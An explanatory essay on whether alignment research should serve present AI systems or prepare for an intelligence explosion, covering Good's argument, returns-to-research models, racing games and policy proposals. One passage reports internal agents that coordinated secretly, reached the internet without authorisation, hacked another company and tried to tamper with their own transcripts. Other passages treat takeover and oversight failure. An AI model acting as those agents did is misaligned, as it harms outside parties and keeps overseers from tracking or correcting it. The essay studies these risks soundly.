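# What Alignment Research Is For: Making AI Beneficial Now or Preparing for an Intelligence Explosion

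## Two answers to what alignment research is for

Alignment research is work on getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do what people intend and to respect their interests. Most people in the field would accept a definition like that, but they disagree about which systems and which interests should come first. Some prioritize the systems already used in companies, courts and hospitals. Their near-term work deals with the harms and benefits of AI that is in use or soon will be, such as bias, misinformation, privacy, reliability and jobs, and much of it is called "responsible AI" or "AI ethics". Others want to prepare for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems that do AI research speed up AI progress so much that years of it happen in months or less. Explosion preparation includes technical work on aligning far stronger systems and on monitoring automated research,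 as well as emergency plans for governments and companies.

The choice matters because time and money spent auditing hiring software can't also go towards working out how to supervise an AI that trains other AIs. People who give different answers sometimes also disagree about whether the same piece of work is an improvement. Someone worried about misinformation would welcome a language model that invents fewer facts. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that someone worried about AI systems seizing control may object to the same change, since it makes the model more competent and so more dangerous unless specific countermeasures come with it. Funders have to decide what counts as alignment before they can choose whom to fund, and public money is already involved. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) mentions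 the £15 million Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute, and criticizes research on aligning AI with human values for remaining mostly technical although its premise is partly social.

### What "alignment" refers to

The worry behind alignment research is older than the term "alignment". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning applies whether or not machines can improve themselves. It fits a program that ranks job applicants as well as it fits a superintelligence, so both camps can cite him as a predecessor.

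The hard part is determining what people "really desire." In a 2020 list that Großmann uses, the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets. A chatbot that writes the crash diet its user asked for follows the user's instruction but may harm their interests. Großmann concludes that alignment is not well defined, because human values differ between people, conflict, and change over time, partly under the influence of AI. That seems right for broad targets, but Großmann grants that developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

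Jha and colleagues sort current uses of "alignment" into three ideals. Task reliability means that a system does what its developers want, and it involves aligning behaviour that they can measure. Social judiciousness means that a system does not create or worsen undesirable social trends in the setting where people use it. This involves aligning more than the software, since a recommender that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wanted can still fail to meet this ideal. Takeover avoidance means that future systems much more capable than people do not pursue goals that would put them beyond human control.

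Near-term work emphasizes social judiciousness, while preparation for an intelligence explosion emphasizes takeover avoidance. Task reliability belongs to neither side. An engineer who tunes a chatbot to follow instructions is doing alignment research by a common definition, but may hold any view about the other two goals. Counts of "alignment researchers" or "alignment papers" can therefore include people and work that belong to neither side.

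### From Good's machine to automated research

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, put the idea of an explosion on paper in a 1959 report. A good enough machine, wrote Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, could go to work designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow that might end in utopia or in human extermination. The important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". So Good raised what people now call the alignment problem in the same passage as the explosion, a year before Wiener's warning. (Turing had gone part of the way in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing's expectation that thinking machines would at some stage take control.)

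The version usually cited came a few years later, in Good's "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Writers date it anywhere from 1964 to 1966. According to Good's own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963 and reached its final form in May 1964. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the year 2000. He also wanted one built, writing in the first extract in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* that human survival depends on its early construction. His one proviso, which *Reconciliation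 Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) quotes in full, was that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a stricter form in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguished AI of at least human level, AI more intelligent than any human, and AI as far beyond the best human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning supports the step from the second to the third. If people can build a machine better than themselves at building machines, that machine can build one better than itself, and so on.

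Chalmers also separated this from a "speed explosion", in which the designers only get faster. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the hardware they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physical limits would end the speedup well short of infinity. Good's argument includes no timescale, and the present meaning of "intelligence explosion", with years of progress happening in months, comes in good part from the idea of a speed explosion.

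The account of what starts the process has also changed since Good. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. It uses "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up the work of improving AI, up to full automation, where AI systems drive the entire process. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement helps produce the next and capabilities grow extremely fast.

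Good's account required a machine better than everyone at everything. On the newer account, a system that could write the code, run the experiments and choose between ideas would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, even if it were poor at running a factory or a ministry. This condition is easier to meet and to check, since outsiders can in principle measure how much AI research AI systems do. But it supports a weaker conclusion, because the workshop's participants disagreed about whether a system able to automate AI research would be good at much else without costly new data and trial and error. Whether progress would speed up at all also depends on how much each round of research yields, which can't be settled by definition.

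### Self-refinement and the closed loop

The process that could cause an intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term. By 2026 companies were using it loosely. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which Axios covered on 4 June in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), defines it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet." OpenAI, quoted the same month in the overview *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems. The two companies may agree on the facts, since early signs can appear before the process itself does,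 and a looser definition lets more things count as signs.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and draws its main distinction between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external standard. For example, a model might draft a program, run the tests and repair what failed, or train on those of its own answers that a checker has marked correct. In the open-ended kind, the system also changes the standard or the mechanism by which it improves.

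Chen and colleagues then ask whether each method improves the system's behaviour in deployment, its training, the evaluator used to judge it, or the research process itself. They also ask who approves the change. A person may review each one (human in the loop), approval may depend on an automatic signal while people audit the results (human on the loop), or nobody may check (closed loop). Nearly all the papers in the survey are about bounded methods whose results people still audit.

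A closed loop differs slightly from open-ended self-improvement. An AI that built its successor without human review, but towards a target that people had fixed, would meet Anthropic's definition but would not be open-ended in Chen and colleagues' sense. The nearest published case they found, A-Evolve-Training, is close to this boundary. It developed a model from end to end, detected midway that its internal score had stopped tracking outside performance, and changed its search accordingly, but people had set its objective and search space.

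Salvaggio, a sceptic, questions what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, since models, training data and graders are separate parts, and an automatic grader that works for one task may not work for the next. Chen and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they find that self-improvement is strongest where a program can verify the answer and weak where it cannot. Salvaggio's objection is a reason not to treat today's coding gains as proof of a closed loop, but it leaves open whether someone could build one.

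### Where the two kinds of work come from

Responsible AI grew out of cases in which deployed software treated people unequally. In 2016 journalists reported racial bias in a program that American courts used to assess defendants. The researcher Kate Crawford, then at Microsoft, cited such cases in a *New York Times* essay that called worry about superintelligence a distraction from them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published work on facial analysis that Jha and colleagues cite as an example of harm from unrepresentative training data. Concern about bias led to concern about accountability and transparency, because a defendant with a high risk score also wants to know how the program produced it and who is responsible for mistakes. Even narrow technical fixes require judgement. Großmann describes a 2016 method that removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from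 a language system but kept the one between "queen" and "female", which meant somebody had to decide that the first was a stereotype and the second was part of the word's meaning.

Alignment developed differently, mostly outside universities. Chalmers reports that Good's paper was "largely unappreciated at the time" and that later discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the independent Singularity Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject a wider audience and more respect. The book's central concern was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016, in research on this kind of danger. Academics and companies then borrowed the term, which had been coined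 for future systems. By 2022 OpenAI researchers were applying it to existing products, describing language models as "not aligned with their users" because the models' answers could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful.

### Taking "near-term" and "long-term" apart

Baum gave the two camps names. "Presentists" hold that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists" that it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI. Baum also noticed that they can start from the same moral principle. If all lives count equally, racial bias in sentencing is an outrage. If future lives count equally too, and there may be vastly more of them, the same principle can push sentencing bias down the list. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described "two seemingly separate communities" and thought it a mistake to see their concerns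 as disconnected. (How often members of the two write papers together is something one can count.)

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went after the labels themselves. "Near-term" and "long-term", they argued, run together four dimensions, each of them a spectrum:

- capabilities: whether the problem comes from current systems or from much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or reach far into the future
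- certainty: whether people understand the problem well or are speculating
- extremity: how large the harm could be

A program that screens job applications and scores women lower than equally qualified men is a near-term problem in terms of capabilities, since employers can buy such software now. Its first effects are also immediate, because some women don't get interviews. But if many employers use the same product, and its maker trains each new version on records of who was hired and promoted, the women it rejected gain less experience, the next version learns from that gap, and the damage could outlast the software by decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise this possibility in general terms when they ask how current algorithms might make inequality long-lasting or irreversible. These effects also differ in certainty, since an auditor can measure the difference in scores this week, while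 the claim about decades is a conjecture. How extreme the harm is depends on whether one firm or a whole labour market uses the program.

An intelligence explosion, by contrast, requires capabilities that no system has yet shown, and its consequences are highly uncertain, but it may not be far off. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This is a company's target, not a forecast, but if OpenAI came close to meeting it, the "long-term" problem would arrive before the hiring program's slower effects had played out. It is therefore safest to define "near-term work" by capabilities, as work on systems that people use or are about to use, however long its effects last.

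Some arguments have already failed because they confused these dimensions. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who tried to answer Bostrom in 2016 with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case never depended on it being imminent. Etzioni and Bostrom's actual disagreement was about whether work on the problem today was important and could achieve anything, which a survey about dates alone cannot settle.

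### Who counts as the mainstream

According to Baum, after early predictions of human-level machines failed, most AI researchers turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and "mainstream" came to mean people who did that and rejected talk of the far future. Asking what the mainstream in that sense thinks of an intelligence explosion would be circular. In what follows, "mainstream AI" therefore means the people who do and publish AI research, whatever their topic or beliefs.

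Most AI researchers presumably work neither on making AI beneficial now nor on preparing for an intelligence explosion. Baum distinguishes researchers who pursue AI for its intellectual merit from those who pursue it for its effects on society, and places both groups among presentists, who focus on near-term AI, and futurists, who focus on long-term AI. A computer vision researcher who thinks an intelligence explosion is far-fetched doesn't necessarily favor auditing hiring software, and may simply want to work on computer vision.

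Many safety specialists chose the field because they already found its arguments convincing. Their agreement that the risk is serious is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had no such reason to be there, though specialists have usually thought about it for longer. Staff at frontier laboratories (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) see unreleased systems and internal figures, such as Anthropic's report that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. But they may also benefit if people believe them. Salvaggio discusses Anthropic's claims about self-improvement alongside its plan to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

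Pooling these groups would hide a large difference in what they have heard of. Toner and colleagues write that the idea of automated AI research having huge consequences is widespread among frontier developers and "almost unheard of" in many other circles. Participants in their workshop broadly agreed that explosion scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now. They came from companies, government, universities and civil society, but they had accepted an invitation to spend a day and a half on automated AI research, and few AI researchers at large would have been invited.

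## The case for preparing for an intelligence explosion

People who want to prepare for an intelligence explosion don't usually claim that one is certain. They argue that it is likely enough, and would move quickly enough, that nobody can safely wait for proof. Written out in steps, the argument goes:

1. AI systems can take over the work of AI research.
2. Once they can, running many copies of them adds a vast research workforce.
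3. The gains compound, because this workforce builds better AI, which makes the workforce larger or more able.
4. Human oversight can't keep pace with progress at that speed.
5. Some preparation therefore has to come first.

Only the step about compounding has much mathematical support. The other steps depend on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and judgements about how quickly people and governments can respond.

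### An automated workforce

AI research could plausibly be automated early. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. AI systems already complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days, and a tentative extrapolation of the recent trend suggests that by mid-2028 they could complete projects that take months. However, GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve, and systems with good benchmark scores don't always make people more productive. Full automation within a few years is therefore an extrapolation, and Chan and colleagues ask only that readers take it seriously.

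In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes a small test he ran as an ordinary user. He asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could in its current environment. The system trained a small model from scratch without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tested a range of changes. The resulting model was poor, as expected at that scale. The test suggests that AI can carry out many of the steps of building AI, but it is no evidence that AI can find the ideas needed to build a successor better than itself.

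The claim about a vast workforce rests on the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained a system can then run a great many copies. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that the chips used to train a frontier system of the time could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues make a similar estimate from OpenAI's capacity of around 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. On one benchmark of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives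 a range of 2 million to 200 million.

This division assumes that OpenAI would spend all its capacity for running models on research, and that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's. The assumption about cost could easily be wrong at first. Eth and Davidson consider an AI that needs thousands of seconds of "thinking" to match one second of an expert's, so that ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. They reply that running costs have been halving about every six months. At that pace, a thousandfold difference in cost would take five years to disappear, though automated research might shorten the wait. A workforce a thousand times larger also would not necessarily work a thousand times faster, since researchers duplicate each other's work and have to solve some problems in order.

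### How the gains could compound

Better software gives a company more automated researchers for the same hardware, but researchers find the easy improvements first. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Eth and Davidson give a toy example in which one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, the four copies need four and a half months, so progress slows down. If the next doubling instead takes only three papers, the two copies finish in six weeks, and progress accelerates. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

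The general version uses the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of total research effort:

software quality = (total research effort)^r

Once AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed, research effort accumulates at a rate proportional to software quality. Each doubling of quality requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But effort also accumulates twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

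If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 256 years | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. At r = 2, the model also predicts infinite progress shortly after the tenth doubling. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point as software approaches physical limits. Those limits may be a long way off. On the rough figures Eth and Davidson use, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and adulthood, while developers were using close to 10^26 to train the largest models of early 2025. If those figures are right, AI has a lot of room to learn more efficiently.

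There would still be a case for preparing if r were below 1. Millions of automated researchers could complete the first doubling in much less than six months. If it took them one month, even at r = 0.7 software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before slowing down.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the human era by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research group that used the number of publishing authors as a stand-in for effort. For image recognition, the median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for less relevant fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the range to roughly 1 to 4 because these figures omit gains from fine-tuning, better tools and new capabilities.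 They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 for fixed hardware, because past researchers had ever more computing power.

In the table above, that range runs from 511 years to 20 months. The adjustments are also informed guesses, and each is large enough to change the answer. Eth and Davidson are rightly tentative in forecasting a 30% to 60% chance of a software-driven explosion if AI fully automates AI research, hardware stays constant and people don't deliberately slow progress.

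Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values of r for three subfields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. They average these estimates and calculate that, if software initially doubles every 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. But for two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends well below 1. The averaged figures also imply that doubling the workforce more than doubles the pace of research, which seems generous given how much work large groups duplicate. If the pace only doubled, with the same r, the tenfold speed-up would still happen, but it would take about 23 months.

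A bigger problem is that some of the gains attributed to research in the historical data may have come from hardware. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance greatly when developers have a lot of computing power but only a little when they don't. If hardware were fixed, r could be lower than any of the historical estimates.

### Scarce computing power, slow experiments and hard-to-automate tasks

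Finding better algorithms requires experiments, which need chips. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence that Chan and colleagues cite suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could experiment at that scale. This helps only if such experiments remain informative, and they may not, because the same improvements let companies train far more capable frontier models. A better reply is that researchers can extrapolate from small runs to large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. No one knows whether extrapolation would work for radically new designs.

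Training time is another limit, since a frontier model can take three months or more to train. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. But efficiency used to shorten runs can't also improve the models, so r would have to be comfortably above 1 initially.

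*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a stricter limit for development cycles that don't get shorter. The model uses the ratio of how much an improvement boosts later research to how quickly research gets harder. If the ratio is above 1, gains amplify from one cycle to the next in a self-reinforcing loop. If the ratio is 2 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain can double no faster than every six months, however large the workforce. Burtsev also shows that fast progress doesn't prove there is a loop, since more money and chips can produce it too. A loop can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and rising difficulty can later end it.

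If AI does 95% of the work, the tasks it can't do may limit overall progress. Eth and Davidson note that human researchers could all move to the remaining 5%, which would then get 20 times as much attention, but this gain is available only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes getting more research out of each chip from widening the share of tasks that AI can perform. Efficiency gains alone eventually stall on the tasks that AI can't perform. The paper nonetheless finds that efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck, with lower returns than capability in 80% of its simulated draws. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the limit set by tasks AI can't do, but they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks those will be.

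None of these limits rules out an explosion, but the replies to them don't show that one would happen. Better data on what AI companies spend on staff, experiments and automated research would considerably narrow the range of plausible outcomes, but only the companies have it.

### Oversight at high speed

If progress accelerates, Chan and colleagues expect people to lose the opportunity to notice problems in AI research and, eventually, the expertise to fix them. One remedy would be to have AI systems supervise each other, but nobody knows how to do this reliably. A misaligned system could also corrupt the training of its successor.

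AI developers have already had containment fail without an intelligence explosion. In 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, hacked the AI company Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident shows that a developer can lose track of what a large group of agents is doing, although it doesn't show that the agents had lasting aims of their own. An automated research workforce would be much larger.

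Governments would have trouble keeping up because human decisions don't speed up along with technology. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

The premise is weaker where defence is also digital. AI can find and patch security holes about as fast as other AI can exploit them, and it may accelerate safety research too. Chan and colleagues accept this but contrast it with biology. Although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. AI may also far surpass people at mathematics or hacking long before it does so at everything, which would give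 governments more warning.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of the case for preparing holds even if software never enters a self-sustaining loop. They give the loop roughly even odds. Their main argument is about the total research done by people and AI. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of it supported ten times as many equally capable systems as the year before, so the "AI population" was growing 25-fold. This growth hardly affects the total while AI contributes little to research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, it largely determines how fast the total grows.

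In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI reaches that point, there is no software loop, and the other trends slow down. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Their model of diminishing returns implies that a century of technological progress in a decade would require about a 600-fold increase. Even after they raise that requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for physical experiments and equipment, the projected growth is about a thousand times larger.

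The argument is weakest where it assumes that extra thinking can substitute for slow experiments, because in fields that depend on them it may not, however much of it there is. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress across fields is what counts, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for slow progress in medicine. That is a fair reply, but most of the dangers they discuss come from physical technology. Governments would find it much easier to handle a decade with a century's worth of progress in mathematics but only ordinary progress in engineering.

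MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important consequences of such a decade "grand challenges", meaning developments whose handling would greatly affect the value of present and future life. These include AI takeover, new weapons, leaders who use loyal automated armies to hold power, the moral status of digital minds, and the ownership of resources in space. They also include "abundance", because great wealth could go to a few people, or bad rules could prevent it from arising. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore treat securing the benefits of AI as part of preparing for an intelligence explosion, and they recommend work that could start helping immediately, such as building AI tools for checking arguments and giving civil servants access to the best models.

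### What people can leave to later AI

An obvious objection to preparing for such a long list is that people should work on alignment and postpone the rest. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve them better than people can now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with this for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, there's limited value in searching by hand for drug candidates today. They would also mostly postpone work on nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late. But they recommend starting now when at least one of these conditions holds:

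- The problem arrives before AI that can solve it. Someone could use moderately capable AI to seize a government, and would then control the superintelligence that might otherwise have restored the balance.
- The opportunity closes early. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources that superintelligence brings to a 20% chance of all of them. They can only strike that bargain while neither knows who will win.
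- Early work changes when useful AI help arrives, who gets it or what it is like. Somebody has to decide in advance, for example, what an AI should do if a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution.

The example of a seized government also explains why they think alignment alone isn't enough. An AI that follows its owner's instructions perfectly is aligned with that owner, and would make a dictator more secure. The plan to solve alignment and leave everything else for later doesn't address this problem. But their test depends on guessing the order in which capabilities will arrive, and they themselves think most of the relevant technologies may be ones nobody has imagined.

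Advocates of preparation defend acting despite this much uncertainty by comparing it to buying home insurance, which has to be done before a fire. The comparison works best for measures that require little sacrifice, such as training officials or drafting emergency plans. A measure that delayed beneficial AI for years would need a higher probability of an intelligence explosion to justify it.

### Three priorities for governments

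In September 2026, Chan and 21 colleagues turned the argument into recommendations for policymakers. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Their participation is evidence that the subject has moved beyond a small circle of safety specialists, but not of what AI researchers in general think, which surveys measure better. The group claims only that existing evidence is consistent with an explosion and that the stakes justify urgent preparation.

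Some advocates of preparing want governments to first find out what is happening inside AI companies, since developers use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them. Governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide spending between people and computing power, and any incidents involving internal systems. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, much as inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

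A second priority is being able to steer or constrain an explosion. Governments could make further development conditional on adequate safety measures, require isolated networks for some automated research, and prepare ways to pause particular workloads in data centres. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from Chan's research organisation, GovAI, includes "a speed limit on capabilities growth" among the options. The full paper warns that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one.

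The remaining priority, adapting to the consequences, includes emergency plans for job losses or loss of control, medical defences against engineered diseases, and AI tools that let citizens detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. Little of this is technical alignment research, and some of it would be worth having even if progress never accelerated.

### Catastrophe as the expected result

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, holds a much stronger view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that AI won't stop at human level, that superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI thinks a sufficiently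 aggressive policy response could still prevent extinction.

Recursive self-improvement is only one of MIRI's reasons for expecting AI to surpass people. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add hardware to an AI far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human brain. Most of the argument would therefore hold even if r were proven to be below 1. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, which in three days went from no knowledge of the board game Go to being able to beat any human player. That is good evidence that human ability isn't a natural limit, but weaker evidence about how fast AI will improve. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself indefinitely, while much research has no automatic way to tell a good idea from a bad one.

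MIRI differs from MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly in how hard it thinks alignment is. Both consider AI takeover a serious danger that gets too little attention. If MIRI is right that current methods will almost certainly fail, agreements about asteroid mining don't matter until that changes. But if alignment has a reasonable chance of success, neglecting every other problem could waste that success.

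### Without a framework for prediction

Conitzer doubts that anyone is in a position to expect a particular result. In October 2026 he attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The group filled a spreadsheet with conditions, including reducing cybersecurity weaknesses, understanding deeply how to align more advanced systems, and making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

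Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because people had different outcomes in mind. If the process doesn't stall, it might produce a much more capable version of today's AI that still acts mainly through computers. It might instead produce AI that runs factories and robots by itself but reasons in ways people can follow. Or it might produce AI whose concepts are beyond human understanding, so that asking people for feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. He isn't sure how one would argue that this last outcome won't happen, or who has thought much about it.

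Uncertainty about what kind of AI an intelligence explosion would produce counts against MIRI's confidence, and equally against Anthropic's suggestion that ordinary bottlenecks would still limit how fast most people's lives change. It also makes preparation harder to plan. Better cybersecurity, for example, would help a great deal with a supercharged version of present-day AI but perhaps not at all with an incomprehensible one. Conitzer concludes that nobody can call recursive self-improvement safe. He also doesn't think people can leave all the alignment research to later AI, an idea he calls "a contradiction in terms". Building that AI would itself be alignment work, and the last that people do, so they would have to get it right without knowing what they were preparing for.

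Developers might go ahead anyway because they expect a rival to. Conitzer models this as a game in which two developers, A and B, each decide whether to start. Starting brings a developer a benefit of 1 but also causes expected damage d, which both suffer equally. If neither starts, both get 0. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's mirror them.

| Expected damage | Both start | Only A starts | Only B starts | Result |
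|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1/4, risks add up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | Both start, and both gain |
| d = 3/4, risks add up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | Both start, and both lose |
| d = 3/2, risks add up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Neither starts |
| d = 3/2, risks don't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | Both start, or neither does |

The case with d = 3/4 is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each developer does better by starting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. This common description of the AI race fits only when d is between 1/2 and 1 and the two developers' risks add together. In the last row, a second attempt creates no extra danger, perhaps because self-improving AI is either always disastrous or never disastrous. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles regardless, the other may as well light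 some too, but neither would light any if they could count on the other not to.

An agreement to hold back needs penalties in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both sides gain by cheating, but in the flammable house neither side gains by cheating, so reliable evidence that the other hasn't started would be enough. Which game the companies are playing depends on the size of the damage and on whether the risks add together, and Conitzer complains that nobody understands the risks well enough to say.

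## The case for putting present systems first

People who want the field to concentrate on present systems can start from the ignorance that Conitzer complains about. If nobody understands the risks of an intelligence explosion, why should it come ahead of problems that people can already document? Behind that question are four arguments that often get run together:

- Present harms are certain and fall on identifiable people, while future ones are speculative.
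- Talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which suits the companies that make AI.
- AI will spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to cope.
- Researchers can check their work on real systems but not on imagined ones.

A person can accept one of these views without the others. An economist who expects AI to spread slowly needn't suspect anyone's motives, and a critic who thinks companies exploit fear of AI may also think the technology is spreading far too fast.

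### Certain harms and speculative ones

In March 2023 an organisation called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training their most advanced systems for at least six months. Over 33,000 people signed it. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's risks to society. They objected that the signatories were dwelling on speculative risks and disregarding harms that the industry was already causing. The same year *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, one of the best-known critics, dismissed existential risk from AI as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". (Most AI researchers seem to have other worries too, since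 only 3% in one survey were most concerned about existential risk.)

The argument is partly about evidence and partly about responsibility. A defendant given a wrongly high risk score is an identifiable person with a grievance, and a court can hold someone to account, whereas an intelligence explosion hasn't harmed anybody yet. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) traces the current debate to the science fiction of the 1990s and calls it "a scandal" that the dream persists. This history is incomplete, since Good described the explosion in 1959, and the idea's origins don't settle whether it is true. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) points out that a person in 1920 would have taken a forecast of the 1969 moon landing for outlandish science fiction.

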